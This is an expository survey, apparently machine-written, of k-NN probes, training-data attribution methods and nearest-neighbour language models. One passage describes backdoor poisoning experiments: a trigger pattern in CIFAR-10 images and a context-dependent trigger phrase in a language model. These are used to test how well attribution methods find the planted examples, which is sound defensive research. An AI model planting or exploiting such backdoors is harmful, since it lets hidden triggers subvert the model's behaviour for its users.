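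| Balanced across visual concepts | 79.4% | 85.4% |
| Similar to images in chosen datasets | 84.0% | 86.7% |
| Final mixture, including ImageNet | 84.6% | 87.2% |

When the network was trained on unselected images, nearest neighbours in its feature space predicted ImageNet labels correctly 80.1% of the time. Training on images chosen to resemble the test material added about four points. Balancing the concepts in the training images lowered the k-NN score but raised the linear one, so a developer using only one test could have reached the opposite conclusion about the data from a developer using the other.

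### How well one test predicts another

In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) ranked 26 self-supervised models on five tests: a k-NN vote, a linear probe, and fine-tuning with 100%, 10% or 1% of the labels. They compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

The k-NN and linear rankings had a correlation of 0.99. Full fine-tuning had the lowest average correlation with the other tests, 0.79. Marks and colleagues also checked how well ImageNet results predicted rankings on eleven other datasets. The linear probe did best on average, with a correlation of 0.85, followed by the k-NN vote at 0.84. Fine-tuning with few labels predicted fine-tuned accuracy on other data better than either did.

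The rank correlation can be near-perfect even when a network's two scores differ by 25 or 44 points, because the network can still come last in both tests. Marks and colleagues also normalised the features before both tests, which puts the coordinates on a common scale. This made little difference to some networks but greatly helped others, especially those trained on hidden patches. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues rescaled only the length of each vector, so some of the masked autoencoders' poor k-NN scores may reflect badly scaled coordinates, which a linear probe can correct through its weights, rather than classes that are mixed together.

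The k-NN score can also be a poor predictor of the fine-tuned score among networks of the same design. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained the masked ViT-H in four ways. One run had all 32 layers from the start, while the other three began with four layers and grew by copying some of their own layers during training. After 500,000 steps, k-NN accuracy ranged from 31.1% to 44.6% and linear accuracy from 72.4% to 78.0%, but all four fine-tuned scores were between 86.79% and 86.84%.

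### DINOv3 layer by layer

A network grown by the same method can match the final k-NN accuracy of a fixed-depth network but differ from it in earlier layers. A 24-layer DINOv3 network with a fixed depth reached a k-NN accuracy of 82.17%, and a grown one reached 82.16%. The grown network classified more accurately in the early and middle layers, and the difference narrowed towards the output.

The grown network also switched from local to global processing earlier. Its patches drew mainly on nearby patches around layers 3 to 6, and then on more of the image. In the fixed-depth network, this local stage came at about layer 11. So the depth at which the class becomes easy to read depends on how training built the network, as well as on its final size and loss.

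When Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained new networks to imitate an already trained DINOv3, k-NN accuracy rose in steps across the layers. In networks grown by copying layers in groups of four, it changed little around layers 4 to 6, 8 to 10 and 12 to 14, with larger gains after each plateau. A fixed-depth imitator also had jumps near layers 8, 12 and 16, so the copying cannot be the only cause. Ordinary DINOv3 training gave smoother curves, closer to the gradual clustering that Doimo saw in a vision transformer.

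### The best spread for an unknown task

If the scale of the coordinates affects neighbours this much, developers might want to control it during training. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue that when the later task is unknown, the best distribution of features is an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud of points that is densest at its centre and spreads equally in every direction.

Two sets of features can have the same total variance, with one spreading it equally over all directions and the other unequally. If a linear probe is trained with a penalty on large weights, there is always some task for which the unequal set gives a more biased probe. Such a task can depend on a direction in which those features vary little, where the probe would need a large weight that the penalty discourages.

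Without a penalty, the equal spread minimises the total variance of the estimated weights. The variance of each weight is inversely proportional to the variance of the features in its direction. Two directions with variance 1 give a total of 1 + 1 = 2, while variances of 1.8 and 0.2 give 0.56 + 5 = 5.56.

These results are weaker evidence about accuracy than they might seem. A least-squares probe trained without a penalty makes the same predictions after any invertible rescaling of the features, because its weights can cancel the rescaling. If the weights are penalized, the probe would do better with the unequal features on a task that depends only on the direction with variance 1.8. The reason to prefer equal spread is that we don't know in advance which directions will matter.

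The k-NN argument depends more directly on distances. Balestriero and LeCun analyse a version of k-NN that averages the labels of all training points within a fixed radius of the query. If the points are denser on one side of the query, that side contributes more neighbours and biases the average. The main term of the squared bias grows with the fourth power of the radius. They prove that, among feature distributions with the same total variance, the isotropic Gaussian makes the bias smallest.

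When the classes are known in advance, neural collapse is ideal for a nearest-neighbour vote. It gathers each class into its own tight cluster, whereas a Gaussian cloud has no separate clusters. Features for unknown tasks must keep differences that a classifier for fixed classes can discard.

Balestriero and LeCun used their result to design a training method that matches views and pushes the features towards a Gaussian along many random directions. This replaces DINO's teacher and its safeguards against identical outputs. A linear probe on their ViT-H reached 79% on ImageNet, below the 83.4% of the smaller DINOv3 network in the table. The two methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to test the theory, especially since DINOv3 also has a term that spreads out its features.

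## Nearest training examples as explanations

A widely used ResNet trained on ImageNet labels a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Stock and Cissé had linked the error to a bias about skin colour. Papernot and McDaniel, whose Deep k-NN check counts neighbours' labels at every layer, looked up the ten training images of the predicted class closest to the photograph in the last hidden layer. These images showed seven black and three white basketball players. The basketballs resembled the football in colour and were in the air, often near the top of the picture. The players often had white clothing and raised arms, as Obama did.

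Papernot and McDaniel then cropped the football out of the photograph. The label changed to "racket", and the closest images of that class all showed white tennis players on grass, dressed in white with a hand in the air. They concluded that the ball had contributed to the first label, perhaps alongside skin colour.

The crop supports this reading better than the neighbours do. Obama's skin colour was the same in both versions, so it was not enough on its own to produce "basketball". But a crop also changes the framing, and painting over the ball would have been a cleaner test. The neighbours add little, because a search within the predicted class could only return basketball pictures, and most of those probably contain a ball. The count of seven black players out of ten also means little without the proportion of black players in all of ImageNet's basketball pictures. Testing the role of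 skin colour would require changing it while leaving the ball in place.

### Which features make a neighbour near

A list of neighbours does not show whether the ball, the clothing or the arms brought them close. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, divide a k-NN decision among the input features. Their method covers two classes and an odd k. With k = 3, a class wins the vote if its second-closest example is nearer to the query than the second-closest example of the other class. If u is that example for dogs and v for cats, the vote for a query x is "dog" when

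‖x − v‖² − ‖x − u‖² > 0

A squared distance is a sum over features, so each feature f has its own share of this difference:

(x_f − v_f)² − (x_f − u_f)²

In the first arrangement of cats and dogs, the query at (4.2, 2) has its second-closest dog at (5, 3) and its second-closest cat at (2, 1). The first coordinate contributes 2.2² − 0.8² = 4.2 to the difference between their squared distances from the query, and the second contributes 1 − 1 = 0, so the first coordinate alone determines the vote.

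The full method averages over several neighbours around that rank and takes about as much computation as running the classifier twice. Bley and colleagues tested explanations by removing features in order of importance and recording when the label flipped. Their method did better than general-purpose alternatives. For neighbours in a hidden layer, the features are hidden units, which have no obvious meaning. But the method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through a network, so in principle the score could be passed from the hidden units back to the pixels. This would show what makes two images close, but not whether the training image affected the network.

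### Deleting the neighbours and retraining

Chhavi Yadav and Kamalika Chaudhuri tested that effect directly in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*. To choose a layer, they took 1,000 test images from each of two datasets and compared the network's label for each image with the label of its nearest training image by cosine distance.

| Dataset | Layer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
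| MNIST | Convolution 1 | 0.962 |
| MNIST | Convolution 2 | 0.977 |
| MNIST | Convolution 3 | 0.979 |
| MNIST | Convolution 4 | 0.983 |
| MNIST | Fully connected 1 | 0.995 |
| MNIST | Fully connected 2 | 0.997 |
| MNIST | Fully connected 3 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | First convolution | 0.328 |
| CIFAR-10 | Residual blocks | 0.756 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average pooling | 0.877 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 0.881 |

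The last layer had the highest agreement on both datasets, so they used it for the removal test. On CIFAR-10 it led the previous layer by four images, and the nearest neighbour's label still differed from the network's for 12% of images.

For each of 500 test images, they deleted the k nearest training images, retrained the network from scratch and checked whether the test image's label had changed. They did the same for the k training images ranked highest by influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test image would change without a given training image. The table shows the percentage of labels that changed.

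| Dataset and method | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, neighbours | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| MNIST, influence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, neighbours | 21.2 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 23.4 | 19.5 |
| CIFAR-10, influence | 23 | 19 | 22 | 19 | 21 |

On CIFAR-10, about a fifth of the labels flipped whether Yadav and Chaudhuri removed one neighbour or 20. They suggest that the remaining examples contain enough information for the network to learn from. This could explain why the flips didn't increase with the number of neighbours removed, but not why deleting a single image out of 50,000 flips about a fifth of the labels.

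Retraining noise is a likelier cause. Random starting weights or a new order of examples can flip labels on their own, and the paper reports no control run in which the network was retrained with nothing removed, which would have measured this noise directly. Nakkiran and Bansal's conjecture implies that two networks with 80% accuracy, trained on separate samples from the same source, would disagree on about 20% of new images. This gives only an idea of the scale, because the conjecture does not cover Yadav and Chaudhuri's networks, which shared almost all their training data, and their paper does not give the networks' accuracy.

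The changes in loss also suggest that the retrained networks differed from the original for reasons unrelated to the neighbours. Deleting helpful examples should raise the loss on the test image, but on CIFAR-10 the loss fell for about 70% of the images, and the average change was negative for every k.

Neighbours and influence functions gave similar results, but the influence test was too limited to show that the two are equally good. To save computation, Yadav and Chaudhuri ran it on only 100 images, searched only 1,000 training examples for influential ones and froze all but the last layer.

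Some later methods account for the randomness of training. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) treated influence as a hypothesis test of whether an example's effect can be distinguished from that randomness. They estimated influence from a single training run and used the estimates to find poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data of a language model with 8 billion parameters.

### Representer points

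Retraining a network for every query is expensive. Another approach is to split a logit exactly into contributions from the training examples. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, start from a last layer with weight decay of strength λ and no constants. Once training has converged, the pull of the penalty cancels the pull of the loss, the same balance that Boix-Adsera and colleagues later used to derive their formula for WᵀW. Solving it for the weights of class c gives

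w(c) = sum of αᵢ(c) hᵢ over the n training examples

αᵢ(c) = (tᵢ(c) − pᵢ(c)) / (2λn)

where hᵢ is the representation of example i, pᵢ(c) is its softmax probability for class c, and tᵢ(c) is 1 if c is its label and 0 otherwise. The logit of a query h is then

z(c) = sum of αᵢ(c) (hᵢ · h)

Each term is one training example's contribution. Examples with label c have a positive α and raise the logit of similar queries, while examples with other labels have a negative α and lower it.

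A large contribution requires both a large dot product with the query and a large α. If the network gives one example's label a probability of 0.9 and another's 0.999, the first example's α is 100 times as large. A nearest neighbour that is an easy example of its class can therefore contribute much less than a more distant example that the network fits poorly.

For a network trained without this penalty, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer to reproduce the original probabilities. With a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the original and reproduced probabilities was almost 1. The refit took about seven seconds, and computing the contributions for each test image then took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions.

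Yeh and colleagues used the contributions to investigate why a ResNet-50 trained to recognise animals misclassified 15 of 181 test antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that lowered the antelope logit most. All four contained antelopes but were labelled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. They concluded that these labels had trained the network to suppress "antelope".

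The four images help explain a low antelope score, but not why deer scored higher than zebra or elephant. Correcting the labels and retraining would test the conclusion. The decomposition cannot replace that test, because it describes how the training examples contribute to the final weights. If we delete an example, retraining produces different weights, and the contributions of all the other examples change.

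### Case coefficients

In *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a second exact decomposition. They draw on Case-Based Decision Theory, a 1995 economic theory in which people value an action by how well it turned out in similar past cases. The value of an action a in a new situation x is a weighted sum of the returns rᵢ(a) that a would bring in each case i, where the weights measure relevance and cannot be negative.

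To obtain similar weights from a network, they freeze its last hidden layer and fit the returns of each action by least squares. The fitted score is

Q(x, a) = sum of αᵢ(x) rᵢ(a)

αᵢ(x) = h(xᵢ)ᵀ G⁻¹ h(x)

where G is the sum of h(xᵢ)h(xᵢ)ᵀ over the training cases. The coefficients are the same for every action. Multiplying all the representations by an invertible matrix leaves them unchanged, although it can change which neighbours are nearest. The experiments add a small penalty to the fit, which makes this property only approximate.

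The sum is exact for the fitted model, which is not the network itself. Yan and colleagues therefore set two conditions. The first is that αᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every case, since otherwise the coefficients cannot be relevance weights. The second guarantees that the fitted model and the network choose the same action:

fitted margin over the runner-up > 2ε(x)

Here ε(x) is the largest difference between the fitted score and the network's score for any action. The factor of two is needed because the network's score could be ε below the fitted score for the winner and ε above it for a rival.

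They tested the second condition on three tasks with real inputs but returns that they constructed themselves.

| Task | Same choice | Condition met | Same choice where not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bidding | 99.2% | 95.5% | 82.6% |
| Approval decisions from income data | 98.3% | 91.9% | 79.1% |
| Credit-card lending | 95.3% | 79.9% | 78.7% |

The first condition failed for all 250 bidding inputs tested. Each had some negative coefficients, and on average 44% of the coefficients were negative. So although the network's choices can be written as a sum over cases, that sum is not the weighing of relevant experience that the theory describes.

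In an artificial task with a known answer, the contributions correlated with the reference values at 0.60, while a version of influence functions correlated at about zero. Each reference value is a case's similarity multiplied by its difference in returns. The decomposition has the same form, so the comparison favours it.

A short list of cases can also misrepresent the total. For one bidding decision, Yan and colleagues list three supporting and three opposing cases. Their contributions add up to −0.70, which would favour the other bid, but the remaining cases add 8.70 and reverse the result. Yan and colleagues also found that removing the ten cases with the largest supporting contributions and refitting the model had an effect on the margin indistinguishable from that of removing ten random cases.

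### When the nearest case is not the most important

Three training cases are enough to show that distance, contribution and the effect of removal are different measures. Suppose the cases are dogs at (1, 1) and (4, 0) and a cat at (1, −1), and the query is at (2, 0.4). Each case has a return of 1 for its own label and 0 for the other. G is then diagonal, with entries 18 and 2, and a case at (a, b) has the coefficient 2a/18 + 0.4b/2. A dog's contribution to the margin of dog over cat is its coefficient, and a cat's is minus its coefficient.

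| Case | Distance | Coefficient | Contribution | Margin if we remove it and refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (1, 1) | 1.17 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Cat (1, −1) | 1.72 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Dog (4, 0) | 2.04 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

With all three cases, the margin is 0.84 and the model chooses "dog". The farthest case contributes most, and removing it cuts the margin by more than half. The cat supports "dog" because its coefficient is negative, which the first condition of Yan and colleagues rules out.

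The nearest dog makes a large positive contribution, yet removing it raises the margin. The fitted margin at that dog is 1.22, above its target of 1, so including it in the fit lowered the scores around it. An example's effect depends on the model's error on it as well as its similarity to the query.

### Influence functions

Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to modern machine learning in 2017. They estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining the model:

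change in output ≈ (1/n) × (gradient of the output)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of the loss on the example)

Both gradients are with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. For the three cases in the table, the estimated changes in the margin are +0.07, −0.02 and −0.05, while the true changes are +0.16, −0.04 and −0.44. The signs are right but the sizes are too small, especially for the distant dog, because the formula assumes a slight change and one of the three cases is a large part of the data.

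Removing one example from a large dataset changes little, but the derivation also assumes that training has fully converged, which is rarely true. For a modern network, H is too large to invert exactly.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* how this estimate relates to similarity. To a first approximation, a training example's influence depends on how the query's outputs affect the behaviour of interest, how similar the query and the training example are, and how the training example's outputs affect its loss. A dot product between representations measures only the similarity.

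They also show that this dot product is the exact effect of an artificial update. If we change the last layer's weights by one small step that raises the score of a training example, whatever its label, the score of a query rises in proportion to the dot product. Removing the example and retraining is a different intervention, so there is no reason to expect it to produce the same ranking.

Even exact calculations of a training example's effect can disagree if they are for different changes to training. For a linear classifier on FashionMNIST, Li and colleagues ranked training examples first by the effect of taking one training step on each example, and then by the effect of giving each example slightly more weight and training to convergence. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a Kendall correlation of 0.04, where 1 means identical rankings.

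### Tests on mislabelled and poisoned data

Li and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong and used several methods to rank the training examples by how suspect their labels were. Of the 10% ranked most suspect by feature similarity, 21.9% had wrong labels, hardly more than in a random selection. TracIn, which adds up products of gradients from several stages of training, reached 83.1% with the best choice of output. Retraining without the examples that TracIn ranked highest raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, while retraining without those chosen by similarity lowered it.

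Part of this gap comes from information that similarity leaves out. Li and colleagues multiplied similarity by the training error to get representer points, and this raised the share of wrong labels in the top 10% from 22.2% to 42.9%.

In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) ran a test similar to Yadav and Chaudhuri's, but with random removal as a control. For each correctly classified query, they removed the training examples that a method ranked highest, retrained the model and checked whether it now misclassified the query. All the removed examples had the same label as the query. They used two image datasets and one language task.

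Neighbours in the penultimate layer were never the best of the existing methods. Among them, an improved version of influence functions did best on FashionMNIST and the language task, and TRAK, which compresses gradients by random projection, did best on CIFAR-10. The paper's own method, which searches for examples whose removal makes the model most uncertain about the query, matched or beat the existing methods in most cases.

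Neighbours did far better at finding the source of a backdoor, a hidden rule that someone plants in the training data. Tailor and colleagues put a small pattern in the corner of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave those images the label of the next class. The trained network then mislabelled almost any test image with the pattern. By design, 50 training images were responsible for each of these errors, and the table shows how many of them each method placed in its top 50.

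| Method | Share of the 50 found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.1% |
| TRAK | 0.9% |
| Influence functions | 5.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 98.5% |
| Information loss (the paper's method) | 100% |

The pattern probably brings the poisoned images together in feature space, so here the most similar training images are also the ones that caused the network's decision. But when Engel and colleagues used a yellow square as the trigger, a filter based on last-layer similarity flagged almost only clean images. The two experiments used different triggers and measures of similarity, so one similarity search can miss a backdoor that another would find.

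Li and colleagues made the task harder by giving a language model a backdoor that worked only when a trigger phrase appeared in a particular context. Some harmless training examples contained the same phrase in another context. Selecting by similarity picked out 21.2% of these harmless examples, about twice as many as random choice. Removing the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%.

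### Scores for whole sets of examples

Another common test, the linear datamodeling score, uses many random subsets of the training data. Researchers train a model on each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it, and measure how closely the ranking of these sums matches the ranking of the models' outputs for a query. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) corrects this score for training noise, which also complicates the results of Yadav and Chaudhuri.

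*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) applied the score to influence functions, TracIn, representer points and TRAK. TRAK remained informative even when computed from networks with random weights, so an attribution method can predict the results of retraining without using anything the network has learned.

Adding up scores can also miss the effect of removing several groups of training data together. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups, in which the model succeeds if it has at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Removing any single group does nothing, but removing groups 1 and 2 together causes failure. Similarly, removing one of two near-duplicate neighbours may have no effect while the other remains, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither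 matters.

### Similarity and influence in language models

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 ways of ranking training documents on seven fine-tuned language models. Rankings based on internal representations agreed little with those based on gradients, and the amount of agreement varied by task. Earlier studies had found that similarity scores that take little compute could replace gradient methods in tasks such as tracing a fact to its source. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that such tasks require the methods to agree only on which of two documents matters more, not on the ranking of the whole training set.

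They did not retrain the models, so their comparison does not show which ranking is closer to the documents' real effect. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids this issue by claiming only that the model represents the retrieved training documents similarly to its output, not that the documents influenced that output.

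## Language models: neighbours of hidden states

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next in a text. This is classification, with the text so far, called the context, as the input and the words of the vocabulary as the classes. Most models use tokens, which can be parts of words, but we will call them words. Researchers usually call the representation of a context a hidden state. As in an image classifier, a linear layer and a softmax turn the final hidden state into probabilities.

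In language modelling, each word is a class, and the classes are far more numerous and uneven in size than in the usual image datasets. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained models on TinyStories, about two million children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The stories contain 29,233 different words, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes. A word occurs about 16,000 times on average, but the standard deviation is over 32,000 because some words are extremely common.

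One context can also have several correct continuations. More than half of the stories begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma comes next in three-quarters of those. Even a perfect model would guess wrong in the remaining quarter, so it should give the comma a probability of 0.75. For language models, the share of the neighbours' votes that each continuation gets therefore matters, as well as which one gets the most.

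### Partial collapse

Models trained to predict the next word cannot reach full neural collapse, in which the hidden states for each class (here, each next word) shrink to a point and the class averages are equally spaced. A space of d dimensions can hold at most d + 1 equally spaced averages, and the models Wu and Papyan studied had hidden states of at most 1,024 dimensions, too few for every word in the vocabulary. Different words can also follow the same context, which has only one hidden state and so cannot lie at the average for each of them.

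Wu and Papyan trained 230 models with 3.4 million to 205 million weights, for between one and ten epochs, to see how much of the pattern still appeared. In larger and longer-trained models, the spread within each class was smaller relative to the distances between classes, and the network more often chose the class with the nearest average. The class averages also covered the available directions more uniformly, although the angles between pairs became less equal. The weights did not line up better with the averages as the models grew.

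The network agreed with the nearest class average far more often than chance, but that is a weak test with 29,233 classes. A more informative comparison used 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data. Agreement accounted for 49% of the variation in their loss on new text, so the link between agreement and loss does not depend on model size alone. Either could still influence the other, and even the largest model tested is tiny by current standards.

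A class average also suits some words better than others. Wu and Papyan list 15 words with several meanings, such as "bank" and "ring", and for 13 of them the class average lies closer to the overall average than usual. For "wave", the distance is 43.5, compared with 106.9 for the average word. Contexts that lead to a wave in the sea and to a wave of the hand probably form separate groups, which a k-NN vote can still handle even though the class average lies somewhere between them.

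### Mixing in a neighbour vote

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, added such a vote to a trained language model without changing its weights. They called the result a kNN-LM. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model over a large body of text. At every position, store the hidden state and the word that comes next.
2. For a new context with hidden state h, find the k closest stored states.
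3. Let each neighbour vote for its next word, with closer neighbours getting much more weight.
4. Mix the vote with the model's own probabilities.

The two formulas are

p_kNN(y) = (sum of exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖²) over the neighbours whose next word is y) / (the same sum over all k neighbours)

p(y) = λ p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y)

where p_LM is the model's own probability and λ is the weight of the vote. In the main experiment, k was 1,024 and λ was 0.25. The store held 103 million hidden states, all from the Wikipedia text on which the model had trained.

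One test passage describes a New Zealand rugby team that toured in the 1880s and made "a significant impact on the". The model alone gave the next word, "development", a probability of 0.124. The closest stored context came from another passage about the same tour and had the same next word. It received 0.998 of the weight, so the mixture gave "development" a probability of 0.25 × 0.998 + 0.75 × 0.124 = 0.34. Other stored contexts also ended in "impact on the", but they were about different subjects and received almost no weight.

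The usual measure of a language model is perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Lower perplexity is better. The table shows the results on new text.

| Model's training text | Stored text | Test text | Model alone | With neighbours |
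|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | WikiText-103 | WikiText-103 | 18.65 | 16.12 |
| Books | Books | Books | 11.89 | 10.89 |
| Wikipedia, 100 million words | Wikipedia, 3 billion words | Wikipedia | 19.59 | 13.73 |
| Wikipedia, 3 billion words | Books | Books | 34.84 | 20.47 |

On WikiText-103, the improvement raises the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct word from 5.4% to 6.2%. Khandelwal and colleagues' best perplexity, 15.79, also used a cache of hidden states from earlier in the test document. In the third row, the small model with a large store beat the 15.17 perplexity of a model trained on all 3 billion words. Stored books also helped a model trained on Wikipedia, but the model remained far behind one trained on books.

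### Why the neighbours help

The first two rows of the table show that the vote differs usefully from the model's output, even when both come from the same training text. If the vote only reproduced the model's probabilities, mixing the two would change nothing.

Khandelwal and colleagues attribute the gain to explicit memory of rare facts, names and near-duplicate sentences. To test whether a network could store these in its weights instead, they trained a second model until it had memorised the training set. Mixing that model with the original improved validation perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the neighbours. Mixing in a model based on short word sequences improved it by 0.2, so matching the last few words of a context is not enough either.

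The choice of layer suggests another explanation, which is that the neighbours' vote adds little when it agrees too closely with the network. Without neighbours, validation perplexity was 17.96. Neighbours helped most when the hidden states came from partway through the last block of the network, which lowered perplexity to 16.06. States from the end of that block lowered it only to 17.07. For image classifiers, agreement between the vote and the network tends to be highest at the last layer.

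Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, tested this explanation by removing the neighbours. They noted that an ordinary output layer also compares the hidden state with stored vectors, but it has only one per word, while their store had thousands of times as many. They replaced the store with a second output layer, also with one vector per word, and trained it on the earlier hidden states that the neighbour search had used.

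| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original model | 21.75 |
| Second output layer alone | 22.58 |
| Original model mixed with second output layer | 20.35 |
| Original model mixed with neighbours | 19.10 |

The second layer alone was worse than the original model, but mixing the two achieved slightly more than half of the gain from neighbours. Much of the benefit therefore comes from combining predictions from two layers, which requires no memory of individual contexts. The truly nearest contexts were also not the most useful ones, since Xu and colleagues got a perplexity about 2.6% better with a fast, approximate search than with exact search and exact distances. They suggest that the imprecision prevents some overfitting.

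### Lower perplexity without better writing

Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, tested whether the lower perplexity leads to better text. They gave a small GPT-2 model the first 100 words of 5,000 Wikipedia passages and had it write the next 150, with and without neighbours. Neighbours had cut this model's perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6, but automatic measures of its writing showed no consistent improvement. Three professional editors and teachers each compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the plain model's version 51% of the time. With only 135 judgements, the comparison could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

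The neighbours had raised the probability of the correct word at only 42% of positions. Perplexity can still improve because of the mixing formula. With λ = 0.25, a correct word loses at most a quarter of its probability, which happens when no neighbour supports it. A correct word to which the model gave a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.26 if all the neighbours support it. A few large gains can therefore outweigh many small losses in the average, but most words in a passage of generated text are of the kind whose probability falls.

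Wang and colleagues also found that the neighbour vote became less certain, relative to the model's own output, as the generated text grew longer. A likely cause is that the model's writing drifts from the human writing in the store, so its hidden states have fewer close matches.

### Facts, reasoning and the right answer among the neighbours

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tried the method on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. One store held 610 million words from Wikipedia, news and reviews, and another 200 million words from mathematics textbooks. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, with perplexity (lower is better) in the first two rows and scores in per cent in the others.

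| Test | Model alone | General store | Mathematics store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 9.70 | 9.32 | 10.37 |
| Mathematics textbooks | 5.36 | 6.03 | 5.22 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 23.64 | 24.00 | 23.04 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 25.14 | 24.48 | 24.63 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 55.80 | 53.80 | 54.60 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 45.72 | 44.28 | 45.63 |

Each store improved perplexity only on text of its own kind. The neighbours often helped a little with simple tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, but mostly lowered scores on tasks that require reasoning. Geng and colleagues conclude that the neighbours harm reasoning, but many of the drops are below one point, so a safer conclusion is that they did not help.

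The failures show that contexts with nearby hidden states can have the same kind of next word without having the same word. Asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the plain model correctly answered Tesco. With neighbours it answered Asda, because a stored context ending in "supermarket giant" had Asda as its next word. Another question asked for the total of three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. The neighbours were mathematical passages in which a number came next, and they changed the correct answer of 11 to 10.

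Better retrieval solved only part of the problem. When Geng and colleagues put the test questions and their answers into the store, the correct answer was always among the neighbours. The mixture's accuracy rose to 95.6% on OpenbookQA, but only to 46.4% on Natural Questions and 49.9% on HotpotQA.

Higher accuracy does not guarantee that the neighbours are relevant. The mathematics store raised Llama-2's accuracy on one set of film reviews from 79.7% to 82.6%. In one example that Geng and colleagues examined, the retrieved passages were unrelated to the review but contained positive words.

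### Neighbour support for a single word

Neighbours can also help to identify which words in a text matter to a classifier. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, adapted Papernot and McDaniel's Deep k-NN check to text. They took the 75 nearest training examples at each layer and calculated the share that belonged to the predicted class, which they called conformity. The importance of a word is the drop in conformity when it is removed:

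importance of word i = conformity(full text) − conformity(text without word i)

One of their networks had five such layers, giving 375 neighbours. If 360 neighbours support "positive" for a full review and 300 do after the word "charming" is removed, the importance of "charming" is (360 − 300)/375 = 0.16. Classifying by neighbours instead of softmax changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points on five tasks.

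This method highlighted an average of 3.65 words per sentence in film reviews, where sentences averaged 20 words. When softmax probability replaced conformity, the same procedure highlighted 5.79 words, many of which seemed irrelevant to a human reader. The two methods also differed on phrases such as "terribly impressive", where "terribly" strengthens the praise. Wallace and colleagues made 66 reviews with such phrases and ranked the words in each from most negative to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.7 with softmax probability, close to the most negative word, and 7.9 with conformity.

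Looking more sensible doesn't make the conformity rankings a more accurate description of the original network. If removing "terribly" makes the network more confident that a review is positive, the word did count against that answer. Conformity describes the classifier that votes by neighbours. Conformity can also miss words that matter jointly. If a review contains four different expressions of praise, removing any one of them may leave the neighbours unchanged.

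The method seems more useful for finding shortcuts. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Some words predict the label because of how people wrote the examples, such as "no", which is common in contradictions. The average importance rank of "no" in contradictions was 2.5 with conformity and 5.7 with softmax probability, where 1 is the most important word. Wallace and colleagues also looked at the neighbours but found none that made sense to people as explanations.

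### When a few coordinates decide the similarity

All these methods assume that the distance between hidden states reflects most of their content. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that this can fail badly for cosine similarity. They studied BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four language models from 2018 and 2019 whose hidden states have 768 coordinates. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is a sum over coordinates, and coordinate i contributes

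uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

In one layer of XLNet, the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words was 0.98, and a single coordinate contributed 99.6% of it. In the final layer, one coordinate had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If two hidden states both have 180 in that coordinate and typical values in the others, their cosine similarity is at least 0.97, even if their other coordinates are exact opposites.

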